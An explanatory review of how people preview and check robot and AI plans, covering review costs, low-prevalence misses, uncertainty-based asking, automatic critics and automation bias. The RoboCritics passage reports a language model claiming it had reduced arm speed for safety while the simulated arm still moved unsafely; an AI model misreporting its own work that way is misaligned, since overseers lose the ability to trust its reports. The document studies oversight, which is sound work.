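In Losey and colleagues' first study, people didn't find the learning robot more predictable than the one that ignored their pushes. One participant thought the robot sometimes fell "into another mode" after a hard push. A preview can help by showing, before the robot moves, what it will do differently.

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) explains that when a robot updates after each correction, the person can see how it interpreted that correction. If the robot instead learns from several corrections at once, the person may not be able to tell which one caused a change. In the two-feature example, a preview right after the correction would show the coffee crossing the keyboard at 10 cm, and the person would know immediately that the robot had learned the wrong lesson.

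*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tested a robot that showed a person, during teaching, which next action it predicted was right. Two user studies, one with a virtual character and one with a robot that used its gaze, found that this feedback can improve both the teaching and people's understanding of what the robot can do.

A robot can produce a correct plan after a correction without having learned the right lesson. The FLEX paper gives an example in which a robot carrying coffee has learned to avoid a laptop, and a phone lies in almost the same place. The robot's route avoids both, so the person is satisfied. Then someone takes the laptop away, and the robot carries the coffee over the phone because it never learned to avoid phones.

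The person therefore needs to see a plan for a different scene. A digital twin makes this easy, since the software can replace the laptop with a phone without anyone touching the desk. The two scenes in the table of lessons, one with the same laptop and one with a phone, are enough to tell all four lessons apart. If the virtual mug goes around the laptop but crosses the phone, the person can say "avoid all electronics" before the robot carries coffee over a real phone.

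## What review costs in time, and when it pays

As a robot learns from corrections, fewer of its plans will be bad, but each plan takes as long to review as before. At 12 seconds per plan, a reviewer who misses nothing finds a bad plan about every two minutes if one plan in ten is bad, and about every 100 minutes if one in 500 is. At some point, review prevents too few accidents to justify the time it takes.

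### Where the time goes

A review can delay the robot in three ways. The person inspects the plan, corrects it if something is wrong, and then waits while the planner computes a new one. If they see n plans and approve the last one,

total time = n × inspection + (n − 1) × (correction + replanning) + execution

Suppose a person takes 12 seconds to inspect a plan, which is about what Rosen and colleagues' participants needed with a headset. A correction takes 20 seconds, replanning takes 28, and carrying the mug to the shelf takes 20. If the person approves the first plan, the mug is on the shelf after 32 seconds. Each correction adds a minute, of which 12 seconds are spent inspecting the new plan. With a planner as slow as SHRIMP's, which could take a minute and a half, each correction would add about two minutes, and a better display would hardly reduce that time.

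How quickly a person can check a plan also depends on the type of preview. An animation of a 20-second movement takes 20 seconds to watch at true speed. Playing it at double speed saves ten seconds but makes it harder to judge whether the robot will spill the coffee it is carrying. A trail of ghost arms has no minimum viewing time, because it shows the whole movement at once.

Review can also save time. A person who has approved a preview could walk away after 12 seconds, if they trust the robot to do what it showed, while a person relying on an emergency stop has to watch the arm for the full 20 seconds.

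In a factory, the robot's time may matter more than the person's. If the reviewer inspects the next plan while the robot carries out the current one, the review doesn't delay the robot. But the planner has to predict where the robot and the objects around it will be after the current movement, so the scene in the next preview may be wrong.

### Guiding a robot through a maze

Green and colleagues timed the same ten people with and without a review. Each person guided the simulated robot past ten numbered points in three ways, in varying order:

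- **Direct driving:** They steered with keys and saw only the view from the robot's camera.
- **AR without review:** They saw the robot and the maze from outside. They pointed with a paddle, said "go there", and the robot set off after the simulated delay.
- **AR with review:** They could also lay out a route with waypoints, look at it and change it before the robot moved.

Direct driving was the fastest method, averaging 332 seconds. AR with review was the slowest, and the difference from each of the other methods was significant. Direct driving and AR without review did not differ significantly. Green and colleagues write in their discussion that direct driving was significantly faster than both AR methods, but their test results support this only for AR with review.

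Review took extra time, but people reached 9.5 of the 10 points with it, significantly more than with direct driving. The robot also had 3.6 close calls on average, in which it came within a set distance of an object, about a third as many as with direct driving. The number of collisions did not differ significantly between the three methods.

Much of this gain may have come from the outside view. AR without review also led to significantly fewer close calls than direct driving, and it did not differ significantly from AR with review in close calls or accuracy. The clearest effect of adding review was that people took longer.

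Still, ten people are too few to rule out a useful benefit. The statistical tests also treated the 30 runs as if each came from a different person, which usually makes real differences harder to detect. But in the review condition, the robot also helped people by answering aloud and warning them when it predicted a collision, so even a clear difference between the two AR methods would not have been due to the review alone.

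Nine of the ten participants chose AR with review as the most effective method. At the end, participants also ranked it best of the three methods for knowing when the robot was about to hit something. But the ratings they gave right after using each method showed no significant difference in their awareness of how close the robot was to objects. Their final ranking may partly reflect how much they liked being able to plan.

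### Live control, rehearsal and pointing

A preview can also make people less successful. In *Online and Offline Robot Programming via Augmented Reality Workspaces*, Thoo, Maceiras and colleagues (2021) had 18 people use an Android phone to make a robot arm pull a peg out of a board and drop it in a box. In the live condition, participants dragged a virtual gripper on the phone's screen and the real arm followed at once. In the rehearsed condition, they had five minutes to lay out waypoints for a virtual arm, using a virtual copy of the board and box on another table. The real arm then carried out the trajectory. If it failed, they had one more minute to adjust the waypoints.

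All 18 participants succeeded with live control, while 13 (72%) succeeded with rehearsal, which was also significantly slower. Participants found it hard to tell when the virtual gripper was centred on the peg and when the peg was above the box. Those who walked around to see the scene from other angles were faster and more accurate, especially in rehearsal.

The study compares two ways of programming a robot, so it doesn't test how well people review the robot's own plan. People also rehearsed without seeing the real objects, which an AR preview at the robot's table would have kept in view. The study is still a useful warning about precise tasks, because a person who controls the real arm can see and close the gap between the gripper and the peg, while a person who rehearses has to get the position right in a picture.

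The case for live control depends on mistakes doing little harm. When the direction of movement pointed straight at the phone's screen, a tiny swipe could move the arm a long way. In rehearsal, such a slip moves only a virtual arm, but with live control it moves the real one and could spill a full mug the arm is holding.

Rehearsal also ties up the robot for less time. Suppose live control takes two minutes, and rehearsal takes four minutes followed by a 20-second run. Rehearsal then takes the person over two minutes longer but occupies the robot for 100 seconds less. Saving robot time was the reason for building the system, since factories often have to take a robot out of production, or even stop the line, to reprogram it.

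A headset can save time if it replaces a slower way of telling the robot what to do. In *Design and Evaluation of an Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Display Interface*, Chan, Hanks and colleagues (2022) used a stand-in for an aircraft manufacturing job in which workers fold and align a membrane over a large mould. In the study, 26 people coloured lines on a whiteboard above a mould 1.6 metres wide. They could reach the edges easily but needed a step to reach the middle. A robot arm could colour lines for them.

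With the joystick, people drove the real arm to each waypoint and pressed a button to save it. With the headset, they looked at a spot on the board and said "set point" to place a green sphere there, then said "execute". In some conditions the robot had to do half the lines, and in others people chose how much it did.

| Method | Average time |
|---|---|
| By hand, without the robot | 299 s |
| Joystick, robot does half | 244 s |
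| Joystick, free choice | 209 s |
| Headset, robot does half | 181 s |
| Headset, free choice | 148 s |

The headset saved about a minute compared with the joystick, whether or not people had a choice. However, both methods let people set a path before starting the robot, so the saving came mostly from faster ways of setting points and can't be attributed to a preview. The robot could also colour the middle while the person worked on the edges, so their working times partly overlapped.

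Everyone did the task by hand first, so practice may explain some of the improvement over working by hand. Two people repeated the task by hand at the end, and they took about as long as people did with the joystick and longer than people did with the headset.

Chan and colleagues measured time but not how accurately the robot coloured the lines. A few participants thought the joystick was slower but more accurate, because they found it hard to place points by looking and the virtual robot sometimes didn't line up with the real one. In a job where accuracy matters, correcting badly placed points might therefore use up some of the minute saved.

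Earlier results on time are also mixed. Chan and colleagues cite one study in which a tablet AR interface lowered mental demand but made people slower, and another in which an AR system raised mental demand but made teaching the robot faster. The effect of an AR interface on time depends on the task and on what the interface replaces.

### A rule for when review pays

Reviewing a plan pays, on average, when

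p × h × L > T + (1 − p) × f × R

The left side is the benefit, where p is the chance that a plan is bad, h is the hit rate, and L is the loss the person avoids by catching a bad plan. The right side is the cost, where T is the inspection time, f is the false-alarm rate, and R is the cost of revising a plan that was fine. L, T and R must be in the same unit, such as seconds of the person's time.

A bad plan also needs a revision after the person catches it, so L is the time the damage would take to fix minus the time the revision takes. If a spill would take 11 minutes to clean up and the revision takes one minute, L is 10 minutes.

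The rule can also give the lowest share of bad plans at which review is worthwhile:

p > (T + f × R) / (h × L + f × R)

If h = 0.8, L = 600 seconds, T = 12 seconds, f = 0.1 and R = 60 seconds, the result is (12 + 6) / (480 + 6), or about 3.7%. Review then saves time overall if more than about one plan in 27 is bad. All of these numbers except the inspection time are made up, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

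| Change to the example | Break-even share of bad plans |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7% |
| A spill takes 2 minutes to clean up (L = 60 s) | 33% |
| The coffee ruins a laptop worth 20 hours' pay (L ≈ 72,000 s) | 0.03% |
| Putting on and aligning the headset takes a minute, for one plan (T = 72 s) | 16% |
| Replanning takes 90 seconds instead of 28 (R = 122 s, L = 538 s) | 5.5% |
| One in five of the errors caught does its damage anyway (L = 468 s) | 4.7% |

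The size of the loss matters most. Review is justified for a spill that takes two minutes to clean up only if at least a third of the plans are bad, but for a ruined laptop, one bad plan in about 3,200 is enough. The minute it takes to put on a headset also matters a lot when the person reviews a single plan. If they keep it on for ten plans in a row, it adds only six seconds to each, and the break-even share of bad plans falls to 4.9%.

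The example's reviewer is slightly better at telling good plans from bad than the average headset user in Rosen and colleagues' collision experiment. An unbiased reviewer with the headset users' average sensitivity would break even at about 5%. People using the monitor were slower and had lower sensitivity, which would raise the break-even point to about 10%.

L also depends on what would happen without a review. If the person would be watching anyway and could stop half of the bad movements in time, only the other half count toward the preview's benefit. The break-even share then roughly doubles, unless the preview also frees the person from watching.

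The rule doesn't account for the effort of reviewing. Participants in the SHRIMP study found viewing and editing a plan more work than only viewing it, and a designer could allow for this by increasing T. The rule is also based only on averages. Someone who couldn't afford to replace their laptop might sensibly review plans even when reviewing isn't worth the time under the rule.

### When bad plans are rare

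Even if the reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same as bad plans become rarer, as assumed in the example, most flags become false alarms. If half of 1,000 plans are bad, as in Rosen and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer flags 400 bad plans and 50 good ones, so 89% of the flags are right. If only ten are bad, the reviewer flags eight bad plans and 99 good ones, so 7% of the flags are right.

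Review can still be worthwhile despite so many false alarms. If each of the ten bad plans would ruin a laptop, the reviewer saves eight laptops, worth 160 hours of pay. The inspections take a little over three hours and the needless revisions less than two. But a person who has changed a dozen good plans for every bad one may start to ignore their doubts.

Research on visual search, such as looking for a letter T among Ls, a tumour in a scan or a weapon in an X-rayed bag, provides good evidence that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell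 from 50% to 1%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one. This shift was large, and it was not reliably smaller in professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than in novices. People's sensitivity did not change reliably.

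The true shift may be smaller than this average. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the comparisons they had identified because they lacked the data.

For a reviewer of robot plans, such a shift would lower both hits and false alarms. If the example's hit rate falls from 80% to 60% and sensitivity stays the same, the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to about 3%. The break-even share barely changes, from 3.7% to 3.8%, because the time saved on needless revisions makes up for the extra misses. When errors are rare and waste little time, it makes sense to require more evidence before objecting.

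The same shift is harmful when the loss is large. If one plan in 100 would ruin a laptop, a review is worth about 560 seconds per plan at the higher hit rate and about 420 at the lower one. The reviewer should keep flagging doubtful plans even though nearly all of them are fine. The search experiments suggest people find this difficult.

Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some tasks where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the shift reversed, and people started to accept weaker examples of the rare category.

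People who review a robot's plans see the robot carry out each plan they approve, nearly always without a problem, but they never find out whether a plan they rejected would have caused harm. They probably learn from this to approve more, although none of these experiments tested that with robots.

Inattention may matter even more than caution. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a coloured T among Ls in 1,420 displays. For some people half the displays had a target, and for the others a tenth did. After one in four displays, they said whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of this difference. If that is also true of plan reviews, shorter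 sessions could help more than telling people to be careful.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other remedies that failed, including showing people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at yet. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect either. Disabling the "approve" button for ten seconds would therefore add ten seconds to each review, but reviewers might not catch many more errors.

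A more promising method is to add known targets. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search 250 displays for a T, which appeared in a tenth of them. Students found more of the rare Ts in those 250 displays when the researchers added 50 displays that each contained a T, or a block of 50 in which half did. After each added display, the software circled any T. Airports already use a similar system, which projects fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they spot one.

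A robot's software could likewise mix a few deliberately bad plans into the real ones, as long as it never sends them to the robot. The planted errors would need to vary. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two letters at once, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in the added displays. Similarly, planted collisions might help people notice collisions but not plans for the wrong mug.

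Planting one plan for every five real ones also adds 2.4 seconds of inspection per real plan. In the example, this raises the break-even share from 3.7% to 4.2% if the reviewer doesn't improve. Planted plans may also lead to more false alarms, as *Individual differences* reports for an earlier experiment with bursts of frequent targets.

The search experiments are most like the job of someone who reviews plans all day for a fleet of warehouse robots. A person at home might see five plans a day and a bad one every few weeks. Their mind might wander less because they would never review hundreds of good plans in one sitting, but they would have even less practice at recognising a bad one. Becker and colleagues do cite evidence that drivers, too, are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

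### Reviewing an AI-planned drive on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that an AI model had planned and engineers had reviewed. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that human planners normally study images of the terrain and set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For these two drives, Anthropic's Claude set the waypoints, using images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

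Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers made only minor changes to Claude's route. In the one example it gives, they divided the route more finely than Claude had through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. They could see the ripples more clearly because they had pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude hadn't been given. Giving Claude the same pictures might have made this edit unnecessary.

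According to Anthropic, which makes Claude, the engineers estimate that using the model will cut route-planning time in half. NASA JPL gives no figure for the time saved, and neither account gives the number of hours spent on planning or review.

The estimate also uses a different comparison from the cost rule. The rule compares a reviewed plan with an unreviewed one, so a review always adds time at first and has to make up for it by preventing accidents. The Mars estimate compares reviewing an AI-planned route with having people plan the whole route themselves. If planning it themselves took four hours, for example, the engineers could spend nearly two hours checking and editing the AI's route and still halve the total time.

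The case for review is especially strong for a Mars rover, because a signal takes about 20 minutes to arrive and nobody on Earth can press an emergency stop in time. The rover can steer around obstacles between waypoints by itself, but it can't see far ahead. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

Suppose a review takes the team four hours of work and catches 80% of the routes that would strand the rover, and a stranded rover would waste 40,000 hours of work. Ignoring false alarms, reviews save work on average if more than one route in 8,000 would strand the rover.

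## Asking for review only when needed, and checking plans automatically

At 12 seconds each, 1,000 plans take a person more than three hours to review. Suppose software picks out 200 of them, including nine of the ten bad ones. Reviewing those takes 40 minutes. A person who catches 80% of the bad plans they see would then catch about seven instead of eight, and might do a little better because 4.5% of the plans they see are bad instead of 1%.

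A designer can also have software check the plan for faults before the person sees it. This works together with asking for review only when needed, but the two approaches fail in different ways.

### Choosing plans by what they put at risk

The rule of weighing the time and effort a review takes against the loss it prevents also works for individual plans. A robot can carry an empty plastic cup across a bare table without approval, but it should wait for approval before carrying coffee past a laptop, even if that plan is no more likely to be bad.

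The need for review also depends on whether someone can undo the action. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a software assistant that browses the web and handles files. A language model checks each proposed action and requires a person's approval if the action is irreversible or potentially harmful. It should also require approval if it is unsure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives two reasons to confirm a command before an irreversible action: the person may have given it by mistake, and afterwards they can't change their mind.

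A robot could ask for review only before steps where a mistake would be hard to undo. It could pick up a mug of coffee without asking, but stop for review before carrying it across a desk, because spilled coffee is hard to get out of a keyboard. It could also shelve a mug without review, since a mug on the wrong shelf is easy to move. Some mistakes can be undone only for a while. If the robot puts milk in a cupboard instead of the fridge, someone has to notice the same day.

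Both criteria rely on the robot's model of the scene. If the cameras missed the laptop, the software will rate the route over it as harmless and won't show it to anyone.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, combines stakes with uncertainty. A language model's answers give the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. The operator sets a loss for each mistake. In Derner's main example, carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, an ambiguous one 5 and an impossible one 3, while an unnecessary question costs 1. The robot then executes, asks or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected loss. With these losses, it executes only if

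P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(impossible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

Suppose the estimate is 94% that an instruction is clear. If the remaining 6% is the chance that it is ambiguous, the right side is 0.30 and the robot goes ahead. If the 6% is the chance that it is unsafe, the right side is 1.08 and the robot asks. An operator who wants fewer questions can change the losses without retraining anything.

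Derner fitted the system on 432 household instructions and tested it with three small language models from 2026. On new household instructions, the average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler methods. One of those methods gave the model the losses and asked it to choose. The system executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. In two unfamiliar robot settings, it was significantly better in only half of the comparisons, but never significantly worse.

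These results may slightly overstate the system's performance, because Derner defined the set of candidate designs after seeing test results. No robot moved in the tests. The system also judges only the instruction, and a clear, safe instruction such as "Put the mug on the shelf" can still lead to a route that crosses the keyboard.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

The best-known method for choosing by uncertainty is KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know". Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built it on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that returns a set of answers instead of one and controls how often the set contains the right answer. It works like this:

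1. A language model reads the request and a description of the scene, and proposes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The software asks the model which option is right, as a multiple-choice question, and records the probability that the model gives to each letter. These are the scores.
3. Before the robot goes into use, people mark the right option in about 400 example situations. For a target of 85%, the software sets the threshold so that the right option reached it in about 85% of the examples. Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly lower than this, so that more options survive, to allow for an unlucky choice of examples.
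4. In a new situation, the software keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold. If exactly one survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks the person to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and someone asks for "the mug" when there are two on the desk. If the blue mug scores 0.48 and the white one 0.41, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If the scores are 0.93 and 0.04, only the blue mug is above the threshold, so the robot picks it up without asking.

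The robot is guaranteed to complete at least 85% of tasks, on average, in new situations of the same kind as the examples. This guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, that the text describes the relevant objects, and that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. Ren and colleagues name all three assumptions as limitations.

The 85% guarantee also applies to all tasks together, including those in which a person helped. In one experiment, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials and acted alone in the other 33%. The guarantee allows 15 failures in every 100 tasks, and it would still hold if all 15 were among the 33 tasks the robot did alone, in which case it would have failed nearly half of them. The guarantee also treats all failures as equal, so picking the wrong mug counts the same as putting a metal bowl in a microwave.

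That experiment used a mobile robot in an office kitchen and PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. The robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. Without help, it completed the task in 51% of trials. A simpler method that reached the same share of correct plans asked for help in 81% of trials. In another experiment, where an arm sorted toy food over several steps, KnowNo asked at least once in 92% of trials. Ren and colleagues had made many of the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so these 2023 figures don't predict how often a current robot would interrupt its owner.

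*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any action it chooses. The software samples ten possible movements from the robot's control model, predicts the result of each as a video, and has a language model describe the results. It then narrows down a list of these descriptions plus "none of the above". If only one movement remains, the robot performs it. If several options remain, the robot asks the person a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide the arm and learns from the correction.

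The method also makes the model list what the person might have meant before it scores the options. In one example, someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. All ten movements may go to the right-hand hole, but the model still has to list the possibility that the person is left-handed.

In tests with a real arm, asking questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by a further 15%, compared with a version that always used the model's first choice. In a task with a cup and two bins, people had to intervene in 6% of the steps of an average run, compared with 10% when they watched the robot and stepped in whenever they liked. This comparison favours the new method because it counts a question as a single step. Each task also had only 20 ambiguous trials. The guarantee now depends on the descriptions matching what really happens, and video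 models tend to predict success too often.

### When a robot is confidently wrong

A robot that is sure of a wrong answer won't ask for help. Calibration deals with part of this problem. If the model was often confident and wrong in the calibration examples, the right options had low scores, so the threshold drops and the robot asks more. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two answer letters regardless of what they stood for. KnowNo still reached its target, but the robot had to ask in 86% of cases.

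The objection is stronger when the scores barely differ between clear and ambiguous requests. For *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, one clear and one ambiguous, such as pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" or "a mug" when there are two kinds of mug. They tested KnowNo and two related methods with four language models. The robot typically asked either every time or never. A robot that always asks can satisfy the guarantee, but it saves no one any work. Having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" often worked better than the statistical methods.

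Newer models can have a similar problem. Derner asked each model the same question ten times and often got unanimous answers, which makes the vote a poor measure of doubt. In two of six setups, a system that relied on votes alone never carried out a clear instruction. Adding separate ratings for ambiguity, feasibility and risk fixed this.

A robot that has misheard or misidentified something has no reason to doubt its plan, so no scoring method helps much. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) gave customers of a robot waiter a single button that meant "something failed". A language model then worked out what had gone wrong and planned again. The robot succeeded in 43 of 50 tasks (86%), eight of them after someone pressed the button, and in 21 of 38 tasks (55%) with other customers who had no button.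 Without those eight successes, the first group's rate would still have been 70%, so the button probably explains only about half of the difference. Some customers also failed to notice the robot's mistakes.

A similar button could let the person preview any plan, including one that the software has classified as safe. A company could also have someone review a random sample of the plans that the software lets through. If a perfect reviewer checks 300 of these plans and finds no bad ones, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the plans let through are bad. If the reviewer catches only 80% of bad plans, the same result raises that limit to about 1.25%.

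### Five automatic checks on a motion

Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, tested software that looks for faults before the robot moves. A user describes a task, and the language model GPT-4o writes a program for a small robot arm. The software simulates the program and passes the resulting trajectory to five critics, programs that each check it against a rule:

- **Collision:** Does the gripper touch an object or come too close to one?
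- **Joint speed:** Does any part of the arm move too fast? One message recommends at most 1 metre per second.
- **Pinch points:** Do two parts of the arm come close enough together to trap a hand?
- **Gripper pose:** Does the gripper move quickly in the direction its fingers point, so that it could stab someone?
- **Space use:** Does the arm sweep through more than half of its permitted workspace, or leave it?

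Each critic returns "OK", "warning" or "error" with an explanation. If the user presses "Fix", the software sends the explanation to the language model, which rewrites the program. The user can read the new code and watch the simulation again before the real arm moves.

The researchers also tried putting the rules in the language model's instructions and having it check its own code. Over three tasks, the model stopped after 2.3 attempts on average, with a quality score of 6.3 out of 10. With the separate critics, it used all five permitted attempts and reached 7.7. When it checked itself, the model would write that it had reduced the speed for safety, while the simulated arm still moved unsafely. This was a very small test of an old model, but measuring the motion is more reliable than asking a model whether its code follows the rules.

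In the user study, 18 people aged 19 to 68 used the system with or without the critics. Both groups could watch the simulation and had ten minutes for each of three tasks. The researchers scored each program from 0 to 10, giving two points for every critic that found no problem and one for every warning.

| Average program score | With critics | Without critics |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling objects | 6.8 | 5.6 |
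| Sorting apples by ripeness | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.6 | 3.9 |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. The difference in the third row was larger, but scores varied so much that it could easily be due to chance. Usability and workload did not differ significantly, so the critics apparently didn't make the work much harder.

The scores came from the same five critics that one group could consult while programming. The study therefore shows that consulting the critics can help people write programs that meet the critics' rules, which is useful if the rules are good. It doesn't show that the programs were better in other ways, and the score didn't include whether the robot completed the task. Even with the critics' help, the average program lost at least three of the ten points.

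People used the critics differently. They turned on the collision, speed and space checks most. One participant wasn't concerned about speed, apparently because they assumed the robot would work behind a barrier. Another wanted to finish the task first and add restrictions afterwards. Some preferred to type their own changes because the automatic ones gave them less control. One got stuck when a fix kept the arm away from an object it could have passed over. Another admitted to being "kind of lazy" and pressing the buttons without analysing the fixes.

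None of the five rules covers carrying coffee over a laptop, so a slow, tidy route over the keyboard could score ten out of ten. The collision critic also measures distances only from the gripper, so the robot's elbow could hit a lamp without being detected.

### Checking the steps, or the model's own preview

It is inefficient to wait for a motion check to find out that a plan's steps are wrong. *VerifyLLM* describes a tool that checks the written plan before there is any motion. It translates the request into temporal logic, then a language model looks at each step alongside its neighbours and decides whether to keep, move or remove it, or to add a missing step before it. In a plan for making tea, it would remove a second "pour tea" step and add a missing step for the tea bag.

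| Average errors per plan | Before checking | After checking with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Steps out of order | 16.5 | 9.5 |
| Extra steps | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Missing steps | 10.3 | 10.2 |

The checker fixed many ordering errors but almost no missing steps. The error counts are probably too high, because each plan was compared with a single reference plan and any other way of doing the task counted as wrong. The plans were also written by a very small model. The pattern is still plausible, since a misplaced step appears in the plan, but identifying a missing one requires knowledge of the task. Leaving out the logic formula made little difference, raising the order errors only from 9.5 to 9.8.

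A formula is more useful when software checks a plan against it, because software can do this exactly, while people are poor at judging such rules. A person still has to decide whether the formula expresses what they want.

*World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in replacing the human reviewer. It gives an AI model that understands images the same kind of preview a person would get. The model proposes a pose for the gripper, and the software draws a see-through robot in that pose from several viewpoints. A motion planner reports whether the arm can reach the pose. The model can then turn or shift the proposed pose and look again. The robot moves only if there is a feasible plan for reaching the final pose.

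In a set of simulated household tasks, this system succeeded 28.9% of the time with Gemini 3.7 Flash. An earlier system that used the same model without such previews succeeded 6.7% of the time. The gain can't be attributed to previews alone, because the new system also chose better camera angles and let the model correct small offsets by dragging objects in the picture. Written and illustrated advice, mostly learned from demonstrations of other tasks, raised the success rate to 75.6%. An average run took 150 seconds and about 31 calls to the model, and it cost 20 cents, less than half the cost of a run with the earlier system.

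These results suggest that a model can find and repair many spatial errors in its own plans, such as a grasp that the arm can't reach. It is less likely to detect that it has misinterpreted the request. If it has wrongly inferred that the person wants the white mug, a preview of a perfect grasp on that mug will pass its check. Yuan and colleagues warn that models used as checkers tend to accept plausible but incorrect actions.

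*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that passing a test in simulation guarantees nothing about the physical outcome until someone has measured how far the simulator differs from reality.

### What is left for the person

Software is the better checker when someone can state the rule and the robot can measure what the rule refers to. It can compare every joint's speed with a limit hundreds of times per second of motion, and it checks the thousandth plan as thoroughly as the first. A person is better at judging a plan against wishes that nobody has stated. They may know that the owner is still drinking the coffee, that the laptop is borrowed, or that a guest is about to sit in the chair the robot plans to pass.

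This boundary moves as rules are added. A designer can use a current language model to generate rules for common preferences, probably including that most people don't want coffee above a keyboard. A person can also turn an objection into a new critic, such as one that flags any route on which an open, filled container passes within 10 cm horizontally of an electronic device. The software can then check every plan against that rule, so the person only needs to look for problems they haven't raised before and check that the laptop is in the robot's model.

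Automatic checks could make people worse at their remaining job. If the interface shows a green tick when a plan passes, the person may look less closely. Suppose the software catches a share s of the bad plans, and the person has a hit rate of h on the rest. Then

share of bad plans stopped = s + (1 − s) × h

If s is 70% and h is 80%, the software and the person together stop 94% of bad plans. If the tick lowers the person's hit rate to 50%, they still stop 85%, more than the 80% the person would stop without the software. The combination does worse than that 80% only if the person's hit rate falls below a third. But the person is there to catch faults that the software doesn't check, such as the borrowed laptop. For these faults s is zero, so the tick lowers the share of bad plans stopped from 80% to 50%.

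Two papers give good reason to expect some drop. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. People miss problems because the aid didn't flag them, and they also follow wrong advice. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether an AI system's answers were correct. When they also saw an explanation written by a language model, they trusted the answers more and were worse at detecting errors.

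People who are required to check may still not see a need to. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a tool with compulsory checkpoints for reviewing research papers. After a short session, 22 of its 63 users still reported high trust in AI-written summaries that nobody had checked. None of these studies tested a tick next to a robot's preview, so the size of the drop in that case is unknown. The participant who kept pressing "Fix" is at least an example of the behaviour.

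A designer can reduce the risk by replacing the single tick with the facts behind it, such as "gripper clears all known objects by 4 cm; contents of mug not checked". The person would then know what still needed checking. *To Believe or Not To Believe* cites research in which automating the search for information often helped people, while automating the decision made them less able to notice errors.

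The interface can also hide what the critics found until the person has given their own answer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that people rely less on an AI's answer when they have to engage with the task before seeing it, but that this takes more effort. Doing this for every routine plan would be tiresome, so a robot could save it for the few plans with high stakes. It could ask the person to point to the riskiest part of the coffee's route before showing them the critics' findings.
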